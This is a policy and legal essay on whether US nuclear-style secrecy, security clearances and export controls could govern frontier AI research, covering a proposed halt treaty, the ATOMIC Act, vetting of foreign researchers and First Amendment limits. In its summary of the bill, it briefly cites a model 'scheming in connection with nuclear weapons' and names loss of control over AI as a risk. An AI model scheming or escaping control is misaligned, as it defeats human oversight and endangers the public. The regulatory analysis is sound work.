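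The fullest version is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, a little below what some well-known models of 2025 used, and require approval for runs above 10^22. Inspectors would monitor every cluster of more than about sixteen H100s.

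The limits on chips would not work for long if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. After five years at that rate, a result that once took 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^21, which is below even the approval threshold. Sixteen H100s could produce it in about three days instead of two years. Anyone with around $500,000 of unmonitored equipment could then do what the treaty was written to prevent.

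So the treaty also restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- methods for training across scattered computers, which would let developers escape inspection;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Governments would have to stop anyone in their territory from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

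The treaty would rely mainly on banning the research itself. Secrecy would cover discoveries made despite the ban, and each country would need a secure system for reporting and containing accidental ones. Scher and colleagues cite the born-secret doctrine as a precedent. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but consider it unavoidable in this case.

Scher's later paper on verification lists 28 ways of checking or supporting such a ban, including government review of monitored research before publication. He guesses that making the work illegal would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on how credible the threat of punishment is. The people still willing to break the law would probably be unusually determined.

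### What each purpose would hide

If an engineer found a way to train a frontier model with half the computing power, a government in an AI race would classify the method, and the laboratory would use it in its next model as soon as possible. Under a treaty halting AI development, nobody would be allowed to use the method, and a laboratory that secretly used it would be committing the violation the treaty exists to prevent. Scher's first example of a violator is "a secret Manhattan Project for ASI", the kind of government programme Aschenbrenner proposes.

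A government trying to win the AI race would also want to hide a sudden jump in a model's test scores from its rivals. Inspectors enforcing a halt would want to see it, since an unexplained improvement suggests that somebody has been doing forbidden research. The treaty would have inspectors, some of them Chinese, check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, so they would need to know what those methods are. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that their plan would give up the American lead.

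The two plans would also treat leakers differently. In a race, someone who revealed a classified AI project could go to prison. Scher instead wants to protect people who expose secret projects and possibly pay them, as American securities regulators do. Those regulators give informants 10% to 30% of the penalties they collect.

The purposes overlap more for weights, because both supporters of a halt and governments in a race would try to stop the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. But supporters of a halt would let people keep using older models, and they have no obvious reason to hide safety flaws, which help make the case for stopping. A government in a race might well hide flaws in a model that its armed forces relied on. It would also keep militarily useful discoveries secret, while the treaty mostly does not address what existing models discover about chemistry or materials.

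There is good reason to be wary of a law that simply classifies "frontier AI research". A legislature might pass it to slow dangerous work, and a later president could use the same powers to continue that work in secret.

### Models that only their developers have seen

Companies already keep a great deal secret without being legally required to. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) calls a model that only its developer's staff can use an "undisclosed model". The institute, a think tank with close ties to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 such models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Some of the delay before release is innocent, because developers need time to train a model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run. Meanwhile, staff use the model to speed up their own research.

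The institute complains that the government can't see these models. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers for early access to models they plan to release, but a company could keep a model for itself indefinitely. Officials know very little about a developer such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.

Export controls left a similar gap. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter not to give two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign national, including its own employees. Someone had shown that users could remove the models' safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, and the department eased the restrictions within three weeks. But the letter reportedly covered only those two models, and some reports suggest that a successor finished training later that month without any controls, which would have let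 foreign employees use a better model than the ones they were barred from.

The institute proposes three remedies. The government could interpret the voluntary scheme to include any model at least as capable as its developer's best existing one. It could make access compulsory. Or it could have companies report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their best internal models can do and how much computing power they devote to them. Reporting seems the best place to start, because officials would learn the most important facts without having to hold copies of the models. It would have to be compulsory to cover companies that would rather not share this information.

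None of this would inform the public, and it might create new secrets. The government arguably commissions any report it requires a company to write, so officials might be able to classify it. The June order already sets up a classified process for deciding which models have worrying hacking abilities. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the administration had not published the framework that defines which models are covered. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and that its reasons for keeping this quiet were unclear.

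### Nuclear institutions without nuclear secrecy

Some proposals would use the nuclear system's inspectors and laboratories without its born-secret rule. The most concrete is the ATOMIC Act, an August 2026 bill sponsored by Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California. According to Deseret News, researchers at the Energy Department's national laboratories would test the largest AI models for nuclear risks before the public could use them, and would plan how to deal with any dangers they found.

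The bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" to include a model producing Restricted Data, helping someone acquire a nuclear weapon, or scheming in connection with nuclear weapons or facilities. It would apply to developers that had spent $2 billion on AI in the previous five years or used a very large amount of computing power in training. It also includes protections for their trade secrets.

This would avoid the legal risk that evaluators without clearances face, because staff at the national laboratories have both the clearances and the reference material. The secrecy would mostly apply to dangerous answers and the tests that elicit them, and the developer would keep control of its weights and training methods.

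The testing would cover only nuclear risks, though, and only large developers. When Deseret News asked about smaller companies, an aide to Maloy argued that many of them train their models on the answers of larger models, so testing the large models would effectively test the small ones. This is optimistic, because a copied model can lose its safeguards and a developer can add nuclear knowledge that the original never had.

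*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes extending the approach to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for models, much as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities, and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check that each model had the safeguards its level required. Publication is essential to this plan because developers need to read the standards to follow them, and outsiders need to read them to tell whether examiners have enforced them.

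The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) praises the 1954 Atomic Energy Act for opening nuclear technology to private companies under a single federal regulator, and calls for similarly clear federal rules for AI. This is a reasonable reading of part of the Act, but the Act also kept the born-secret rule.

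## Security clearances for laboratory staff

A secrecy law needs a rule about who may know the secrets, and in the United States that rule is the security clearance. Aschenbrenner wanted AI researchers to hold clearances, and the NSA is considering them for people who use AI to break codes. Clearances would probably be a bigger change for most laboratories than secrecy itself, because laboratories already keep secrets but hire from all over the world.

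### How a person gets a clearance

An employer must sponsor each employee's application for a clearance, and the employer first needs its own, called a facility clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a government agency or an already cleared company must sponsor the employer for a facility clearance because the work requires access to classified information. Until the facility clearance is granted, the regulations bar the company and all its staff from seeing anything classified.

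The company's senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for detecting insider threats must all hold clearances and must normally be US citizens, so a laboratory whose chief executive was a foreign citizen would have an immediate problem. Anyone else with power over the company, such as a majority shareholder, may also need a clearance, or the board must formally exclude that person from classified matters.

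Each applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts most of the investigations, checking records and interviewing people who know the applicant. Officials called adjudicators then judge the results against thirteen guidelines that the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2016. The guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, money, drugs, crime and the handling of protected information, among other things. Having parents in Shanghai, for example, raises a foreign-influence concern even if the researcher has done nothing wrong. The Energy Department uses the same guidelines for access to nuclear secrets.

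Staff with a security clearance may see only the secrets their jobs require, a rule known as need to know.

Non-citizens do not qualify for clearances. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes the only exception, a Limited Access Authorization, which covers a single project, goes no higher than Secret and ends with the project. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the Defense Department may grant one only to a non-citizen whose expertise no cleared or clearable citizen can supply. Some AI researchers could plausibly meet that test. But each authorization applies to one person, and it would be odd for an agency to argue that hundreds of people at one company were each irreplaceable.

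### Life with a clearance

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people about every five years. Since the early 2020s it has used continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records raise an alert when something changes. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that about 984,000 contractor staff are enrolled. An unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new project, and the government gives no deadline for resolving alerts.

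The Federal Register's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) also requires cleared contractor staff to report foreign travel and foreign contacts. Their employer must report adverse information about them, even after they leave, and generally can't be sued for defamation over these reports. At an international laboratory, a researcher might have to report friendships with foreign colleagues.

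Cleared staff sign an agreement to protect classified information even after they leave the job, for as long as it stays classified, which can mean for life. People with access to intelligence secrets must also get government approval before they publish their writing, a process called prepublication review. AI researchers change employers often, and one who learned a classified training method could not use it at an uncleared start-up or teach it at a university. The researcher would also have to remember for decades which ideas came from classified work.

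### How long it takes

ClearanceJobs gives the latest average for a contractor employee's first Top Secret clearance as 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A Secret clearance takes 197 days on average. These averages include every case, whereas older ones usually left out the slowest tenth.

Official reports often give more favorable figures because they measure something else. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, gives 60 days for Top Secret cases and 40 for Secret ones, but it counts only the investigation and only the fastest 90% of cases. The same report shows the backlog rising from 98,000 cases in January to over 152,000. According to Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, GAO also found errors in 36 of the 42 statistics it sampled from one quarter of 2024, although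 agencies have since corrected the main mistake.

Some citizens can start earlier on a temporary clearance, which lasts up to a year. Nobody publishes how long these clearances take to get. DCSA says AI is cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*), but even an instant investigation would leave the average Top Secret applicant waiting 146 days.

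A laboratory can't avoid the delay by clearing everybody in advance. Jones points out that contractors may request only as many clearances as they need and may not build up a "cache of cleared employees".

### Refusal, revocation and the courts

Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two earlier convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base required a clearance, so he lost his job. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal.

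In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could not review the Navy's reasons for refusing Thomas Egan a security clearance. The Board could check only whether the Navy had followed the required procedure, whether Egan's job needed a clearance, whether the Navy had in fact refused him one, and whether he could have moved to another post. The Court wrote that no one has a "right" to a clearance. Officials may grant one only when doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so they should refuse when in doubt. The Court added that they may refuse for reasons unrelated to a person's conduct, such as having close relatives in a hostile country.

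An employee who is denied a clearance still has some procedural protections. The Navy gave Egan its reasons, a chance to see the evidence and reply, and an internal appeal. But the executive branch made every decision in that process.

Egan was a government employee, unlike most laboratory staff, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applied much the same rule to a defence contractor's employee in *Dorfmont v. Brown* (1990). It agreed with the trial judge that the courts could not review the decision to revoke the employee's clearance. Some lawyers think this line of cases has gone too far. Fisher's *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009) argues that the Supreme Court was only interpreting a statute about one board, and that officials have stretched its remarks about presidential power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights*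 describes whether courts can hear claims that a refusal was discriminatory or punished protected speech as "a recurring source of confusion".

Losing a clearance would hurt an AI researcher more than it hurts most contractors' staff. An engineer who loses a clearance at an aerospace company can often move to a civilian project. If the law required clearances for all frontier research, losing one would end a researcher's career in frontier AI, at least in the United States.

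### A laboratory with 1,000 technical staff

No AI company publishes the citizenship of its researchers. The best figures are in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a Just Security article by the lawyers Khawam and Schnabel (2026). It cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and a survey of authors at leading AI conferences, 38% of whom had taken their first degree in China.

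Neither figure measures citizenship. Many foreign-born researchers have become US citizens, and some researchers educated abroad were citizens from birth. Leading researchers are also probably more international than the engineers who keep the computers running. The number of non-citizens in the following example is therefore a guess.

Suppose the government makes nearly all the work of a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff Top Secret. Assume that:

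- 700 are foreign-born or foreign-educated, and 300 of these are US citizens, which makes 600 citizens and 400 non-citizens in all;
- nobody already has a clearance;
- 5% of the citizens fail or give up;
- the others each take the average 243 days.

The laboratory would lose 430 people from the secret work: all 400 non-citizens and 30 citizens. The other 570 would each wait about eight months, or roughly 380 person-years in total. Nobody could lawfully do the work on the first day, so a real law would need a transition period. The table shows how much these figures depend on the guess about citizenship.

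| Assumed non-citizens per 1,000 staff | Excluded | Cleared in the end | Person-years spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 288 | 712 | about 470 |
| 400 | 430 | 570 | about 380 |
| 550 | 573 | 427 | about 280 |

Temporary clearances could shorten the wait. If 400 of the 570 got one within 30 days (another assumption), the total wait would fall to about 150 person-years. But a temporary clearance doesn't give access to Restricted Data unless the holder already has a final Secret clearance, so a law modeled closely on the nuclear rules would lose most of this benefit. Limited Access Authorizations would not help, because they don't allow access above Secret.

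The clearance system could probably handle the extra applicants. Five such laboratories would add 3,000, about 2% of the present backlog. These applicants would likely wait longer than average, though, because investigators need more time to check relatives, jobs and degrees abroad.

Noncitizens would be permanently excluded unless they became citizens, and this would affect the leading researchers most, if they are indeed the most international group. The Manhattan Project would have struggled under today's citizenship rule. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942.

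Clearances would also shut out people the government might want in an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that most American experts in AI security work outside government and that existing hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring them in during a crisis.

### The case for vetting

Foreign governments try to get inside AI companies. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation of how the companies have responded. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. In a securities filing, Anthropic disclosed that people had applied for jobs under false identities and warned that foreign states might pressure employees after they join.

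The clearest public case of theft is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer. He copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly involved with Chinese technology companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. War on the Rocks (2025) criticised such prosecutions as "fundamentally reactive" because they catch spies only after the theft.

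A company can't fully vet its own staff because it has no access to intelligence files. It may not know, for example, that an applicant's former supervisor works for a foreign security service. That is a good reason for the government to be involved. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must stop treating laboratory security as a private business decision. Congress has moved in this direction. According to ClearanceJobs, the Intelligence Authorization Act calls for an "AI Security Playbook" that covers personnel vetting, clearance decisions and insider threats.

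Citizenship is less obviously the right thing to check. *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* (Casiano, 2026) quotes advocacy groups that describe foreign nationals at AI companies as a security threat. Yet two of the most damaging American spies of the late Cold War, Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, were native-born citizens who kept their clearances for years while selling secrets to Moscow. A clearance rule would have kept Ding away from classified files, but software that detected his copying might also have stopped him, and it would work against citizens too.

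### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and worked on secret military projects during World War II. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship. In June 1950 the government withdrew his clearance, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it, and nobody ever showed that he had spied.

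Without a clearance, Qian could not continue most of his research, and he decided to go back to China. The US government stopped him from leaving, detained him for about two weeks, and confined him to the Los Angeles area for five years, partly so that what he knew would go out of date. He finally left in September 1955, while the two countries were negotiating over detained citizens. The next year he took charge of China's new missile research academy, and in 1966 China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

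Losing Qian to China was about as bad an outcome as a security system can produce, although China might have built missiles without him and he might have gone home anyway. The Soviet Union supplied China with rockets and engineers until 1960, and Qian's father lived there. The five-year delay may have protected particular secrets, but Qian could still train engineers and organise a programme. AI methods go out of date faster than rocket designs did, so a delay would protect them better, but the talent would still leave. Khawam and Schnabel describe China as the main alternative destination for AI researchers and note that it recruits them actively. The policy might be a net loss if only a handful of the best of the 400 non-citizens in the example went there.

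The White House seems to recognize the danger of excluding foreign researchers. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) reports that the administration's August 2026 science strategy promised to attract and retain "top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security. Clearance rules that bar those researchers from the work would make that difficult.

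### J. Robert Oppenheimer

J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. In 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead with the programme, and Oppenheimer made enemies, including Lewis Strauss, who later chaired the Commission.

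In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Its charges listed his prewar ties to left-wing friends and relatives, most of which officials had known about when they cleared him, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing in 1954, the Commission's lawyer used classified documents that Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance to read. The FBI had also been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The panel found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners upheld the result four to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract expired.

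The case against Oppenheimer had some substance. He admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and the commissioners said they relied on that and on his associations, not on his advice about the bomb. But his contract was due to expire the day after their decision, and they could have let it lapse. Ruling against him anyway makes most sense if the aim was to discredit him as an adviser. In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy cancelled the decision, citing a flawed process.

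An AI researcher who argues that a government model is too dangerous to deploy, or who reports a safety problem outside approved channels, would be in a similar position. An official who wanted to remove that researcher wouldn't need to mention the argument or the report. Most people have a debt, an old friendship or an unreported trip that fits one of the thirteen clearance guidelines, and after *Egan* a court is unlikely to ask whether that was the real reason.

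### The June 2026 directive

The government has already tried to exclude foreigners from frontier models. An export control letter barred them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter came on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the export controls, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It shut off both models for all customers because it could not determine their nationalities. On 26 June the department allowed a limited group of vetted users to access Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. HSF Kramer describes the controls as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' nationality.

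The interruption lasted at most eighteen days for foreign employees, a short time but most of a month's work for a researcher whose job is to study or improve the company's best model. The order also affected other companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* warned that a business could unknowingly make a deemed export if its internal software passed a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

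Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American laboratories from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after companies objected. A few days before the letter, the president had signed a memorandum directing the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies with vetting, which would make it easier to keep foreign staff.

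Export rules normally exclude fewer people than clearances do, because they treat permanent residents like citizens. If half of the 400 non-citizens in the example held green cards, an ordinary export control would affect only the other 200, and the government could grant licenses for some of them.

### Vetting by risk

Khawam and Schnabel propose that laboratories borrow the technology control plans that defence and semiconductor companies already use. These plans set out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions, and cover physical and computer security, staff training and screening. Laboratories would have to adapt them because an AI model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file. They would therefore log employees' queries to internal models and the models' outputs.

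The amount of vetting would depend on the damage a person could do. Most employees would face only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or who test models for weapons and hacking abilities, would also answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation. If these groups numbered 800, 170 and 30 in the example, with non-citizens spread evenly among them, 12 non-citizens would face the toughest checks and 68 the intermediate ones. A clearance rule would exclude all 400 non-citizens.

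Background checks look much better than a citizenship rule, but disclosure laws complicate them. California requires employers who buy certain background reports to tell the applicant what they are investigating and to offer a copy, which could alert someone suspected of espionage. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. The company would then have nothing sensitive to disclose, but someone could lose a job over evidence that neither they nor their employer had seen.

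Chinese citizens would still face restrictions because the export rules have exceptions for nationals of partner countries but nothing comparable for them. They would each need an individual licence before doing any work that involved controlled technology. The policy is to refuse licences for military technology, so a laboratory might have to keep Chinese citizens on its staff out of some weapons tests entirely, however well they did in the vetting.

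A technology control plan works for unclassified technology covered by export rules, but it can't replace a clearance once information is classified. If the government made training methods secret by law, the citizenship rule for clearances would apply to everyone who worked on them, including foreign researchers who had already passed the laboratory's strictest checks.

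## Whether the US Constitution would allow it

Researchers who could no longer publish, and companies that could no longer use their own methods, could challenge a secrecy law in court. Their main argument would be that the law violates the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. The most detailed analysis is *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous AI research, so their doubts about classification deserve attention. But on its page for the first version, credited to Mark, MIRI calls the work a starting point in an area outside the supervising team's expertise. Mark and Scher also misread some of the cases.

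### Research papers

A research paper explains ideas to other people, so courts would almost certainly treat it as speech. Mark and Scher think a company's papers might get somewhat less protection than a university's. An order against publishing either would be a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional.

The leading case concerned the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court refused, by six votes to three, to stop two newspapers from publishing it. In an unsigned opinion of a few paragraphs, the Court held that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justification, but did not specify what would meet that burden.

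The justices wrote separate opinions. Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no restraints on the press. William Brennan would have allowed one only on proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea. Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Only those two justices adopted this test, though Mark and Scher attribute it to the whole Court. Lower courts have used it since, and would probably apply something similar to an AI paper.

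Suppose a laboratory wants to publish a method that halves the cost of training a frontier model. The government could easily show that any harm would be irreparable, because nobody can recall a paper from the internet. It would have much more trouble showing that the harm would be "direct" and "immediate", because a rival would have to read the paper, obtain the chips, spend months training a model and then decide to do harm with it. Showing that harm was likely would not be enough. Justice White voted to let the newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers even though he was confident that publication would do substantial damage.

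The government would have a much stronger case against a paper containing a working attack on the encryption banks use, because a reader could use the attack the same day. Judges may also relax the test when the stakes frighten them, as one did in the *Progressive* case even though a hydrogen bomb takes years to build.

Mark and Scher conclude that a restraint on AI research would need hard evidence of danger. They found no clear precedent for a restraint based on speculative risks, even the risk of extinction. The evidence that models can find serious security flaws has improved since they wrote, but the case that humanity will lose control of AI still depends heavily on forecasts.

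The government could avoid the prior-restraint test by punishing people after they publish. White wrote that he would have no difficulty upholding convictions on facts that did not justify an injunction, and he pointed to a statute that makes it a crime to publish classified information about codes and ciphers. Mark and Scher call research classification a "classic prior restraint". That is right if researchers need approval before publishing or if the government seeks an injunction. It is less clearly right if the law only punishes publication afterwards, although the threat of prison would silence most researchers just as well.

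Such a law would still restrict speech because of its content, so it would face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Laws seldom survive this test, but Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution. The government didn't have to prove that an attack was imminent. However, that case involved help given directly to listed groups, whereas a scientific paper is addressed to everybody.

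### Code and weights

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, in instructions in English, and in source code. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export any of the three. He sued, and the department then dropped its claim over the paper.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine. The majority replied that people also read code, and that expression doesn't lose its protection merely because it is useful. The dissenting judge thought that most people who receive encryption code want to run it, so exporting it is more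 like supplying a tool.

The licensing rules failed because officials had almost unlimited discretion, could delay indefinitely by referring an application to the president, and faced no court review. A licensing system for AI code would therefore need clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt access to a judge, and the government would probably have to justify each refusal.

*Bernstein* is not a binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, a short order). The government loosened its encryption rules a few months later, and the larger panel never ruled. Mark and Scher mistakenly write that the government withdrew the case. Two other federal appeals courts have since held that the First Amendment covers source code, but they allowed the government to take into account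 what the code does.

Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write algorithms in languages such as Python and discuss them with each other, whereas weights instruct a machine and nobody discusses the individual numbers. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which is sensible. But they also say that *Bernstein* denied object code protection, when the Ninth Circuit expressly gave no opinion on it because the case didn't involve any.

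There is a reasonable case that the First Amendment protects model weights. Researchers who study how models work internally exchange weights and examine them to check each other's claims. Bernstein won partly because cryptographers gave sworn statements about how they used code, and AI researchers could give similar ones. A challenger could also argue that a model's weights produce text, which the public has a right to receive. Mark and Scher accept that text a person writes with a model is that person's speech.

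Still, the case against First Amendment protection for model weights seems stronger. Most people who download weights want to run the model, and weights that stay on a company's servers communicate nothing to anyone. Even if a court treated weights as speech, it could uphold a rule aimed at what the weights do. Courts have upheld controls on files for printing guns, for example, and allowed a prosecution over the export of software that simulates nuclear reactors. A court would be much less likely to uphold a rule that allowed the release only of models whose outputs express approved political opinions.

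### A clear grant of power from Congress

In 1971, a suitable statute might have won the government the votes of Justice White, Justice Thurgood Marshall or both. White objected to an injunction "at least in the absence of" express and limited authorisation from Congress. Marshall voted against the government almost entirely because Congress had not authorised the injunction and had refused at least twice to give the president the power he was claiming.

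A federal agency would also need a statute to classify private AI research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of major economic or political importance. Two years later, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear laws. AI easily counts as a major question because private investment in it passed $100 billion in 2024, according to Mark and Scher.

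A president might try to act without waiting for Congress by using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Biden administration used for part of its 2023 order on AI. Mark and Scher argue that the Act exists to secure supplies for national defence, and that using it to suppress research would reverse its purpose. Their argument is persuasive against a general classification scheme, though it doesn't affect the existing statutes on patents and exports, which explicitly grant narrower powers. The government would probably reply that national security is different, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh observed in 2025 that the Court had not applied the major-questions rule in that area.

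Even a clear statute might work too slowly. Mark and Scher calculate that a significant regulation can require up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 more days of review. Approval to collect information from companies can take another 208 days. There are already exceptions for military matters and emergencies, but Mark and Scher want Congress to write exemptions into the statute so that an agency need not rely on the existing exceptions.

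### People who agree to secrecy

The government has much more power over people who have promised to keep its secrets. Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and signed an agreement to let the agency review anything he wrote about it before publication. After leaving, he published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government sued him, but conceded for the purposes of the lawsuit that the book contained no classified information.

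The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled against Snepp in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), without hearing oral argument. It called the agreement a reasonable way to protect intelligence work and awarded the government all his profits from the book. The majority wrote in a footnote that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions even without a written agreement. Three justices dissented, pointing out that Congress had never authorised taking the profits.

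Lower courts still follow *Snepp*. In 2021 a federal appeals court relied on it to uphold prepublication review against a challenge by former officials, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of First Amendment law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Knight Institute's page *Edgar v. Haines*. The ACLU's *Edgar v. Haines Reply to Brief in Opposition* (2022) had argued that *Snepp* conflicts with the Court's own limits on licensing speech. That criticism is fair, but only the Supreme Court can overrule *Snepp*.

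Such an agreement doesn't automatically entitle the government to an injunction. Under *Snepp*, if the CIA and an author disagree about sensitive passages, the agency must go to court to stop publication. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that in 2020 a judge refused to block a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser, although the government said he had not completed the review. Copies had already gone out to booksellers.

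A researcher at an AI laboratory who took a clearance to work on a classified government project would be in much the same position as Snepp. It is doubtful whether *Snepp* would cover a researcher who needed a clearance only because Congress had closed the whole field to anyone without one. Snepp chose to work for the CIA and learned its secrets there, whereas this researcher would be promising silence about methods that a private company had invented, in order to keep an existing job. A court might well decide that the researcher had not made that promise freely.

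### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given federal regulators test data about its pesticides. The Court held that the company could claim compensation if regulators disclosed or used data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality. It could not do so for data submitted after Congress changed the terms, because by then it knew that regulators could disclose or use the data.

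If officials copied a laboratory's weights today and gave them to a defence contractor, the laboratory would have a strong claim under *Monsanto*. Its claim would be much weaker if Congress first passed a law making access to the weights a condition of a licence, and the laboratory then trained a new model under that law.

A ban on using a method is harder to call a taking, because the company still owns the secret and no competitor learns it. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for other mining. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing, since it had not taken over the mines. In peacetime, courts usually weigh the owner's loss, its reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. A company that had spent billions of dollars on a model and could no longer sell access to it would have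 a serious argument that the ban was a taking.

If the company won, it would normally receive money rather than get its model back. It might also struggle to prove its loss if the government used the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court.

### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may ask a laboratory not to publish something, and argue forcefully for it, but they may not threaten the laboratory into silence. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a distributor lists of books it considered bad for young people. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but its notices hinted at prosecution and officers made follow-up visits. The Supreme Court held that the distributor had not stopped selling the books voluntarily.

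The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, allegedly told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this would be unlawful coercion if the National Rifle Association could prove it. An offer not to penalize violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute. The case had not reached trial, so the Court did not decide what Vullo had said.

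Courts ask whether a reasonable person would have understood an official to be threatening government action in order to suppress speech. They consider the official's wording and powers, how the recipient reacted, and whether the official mentioned consequences, but no single factor is decisive.

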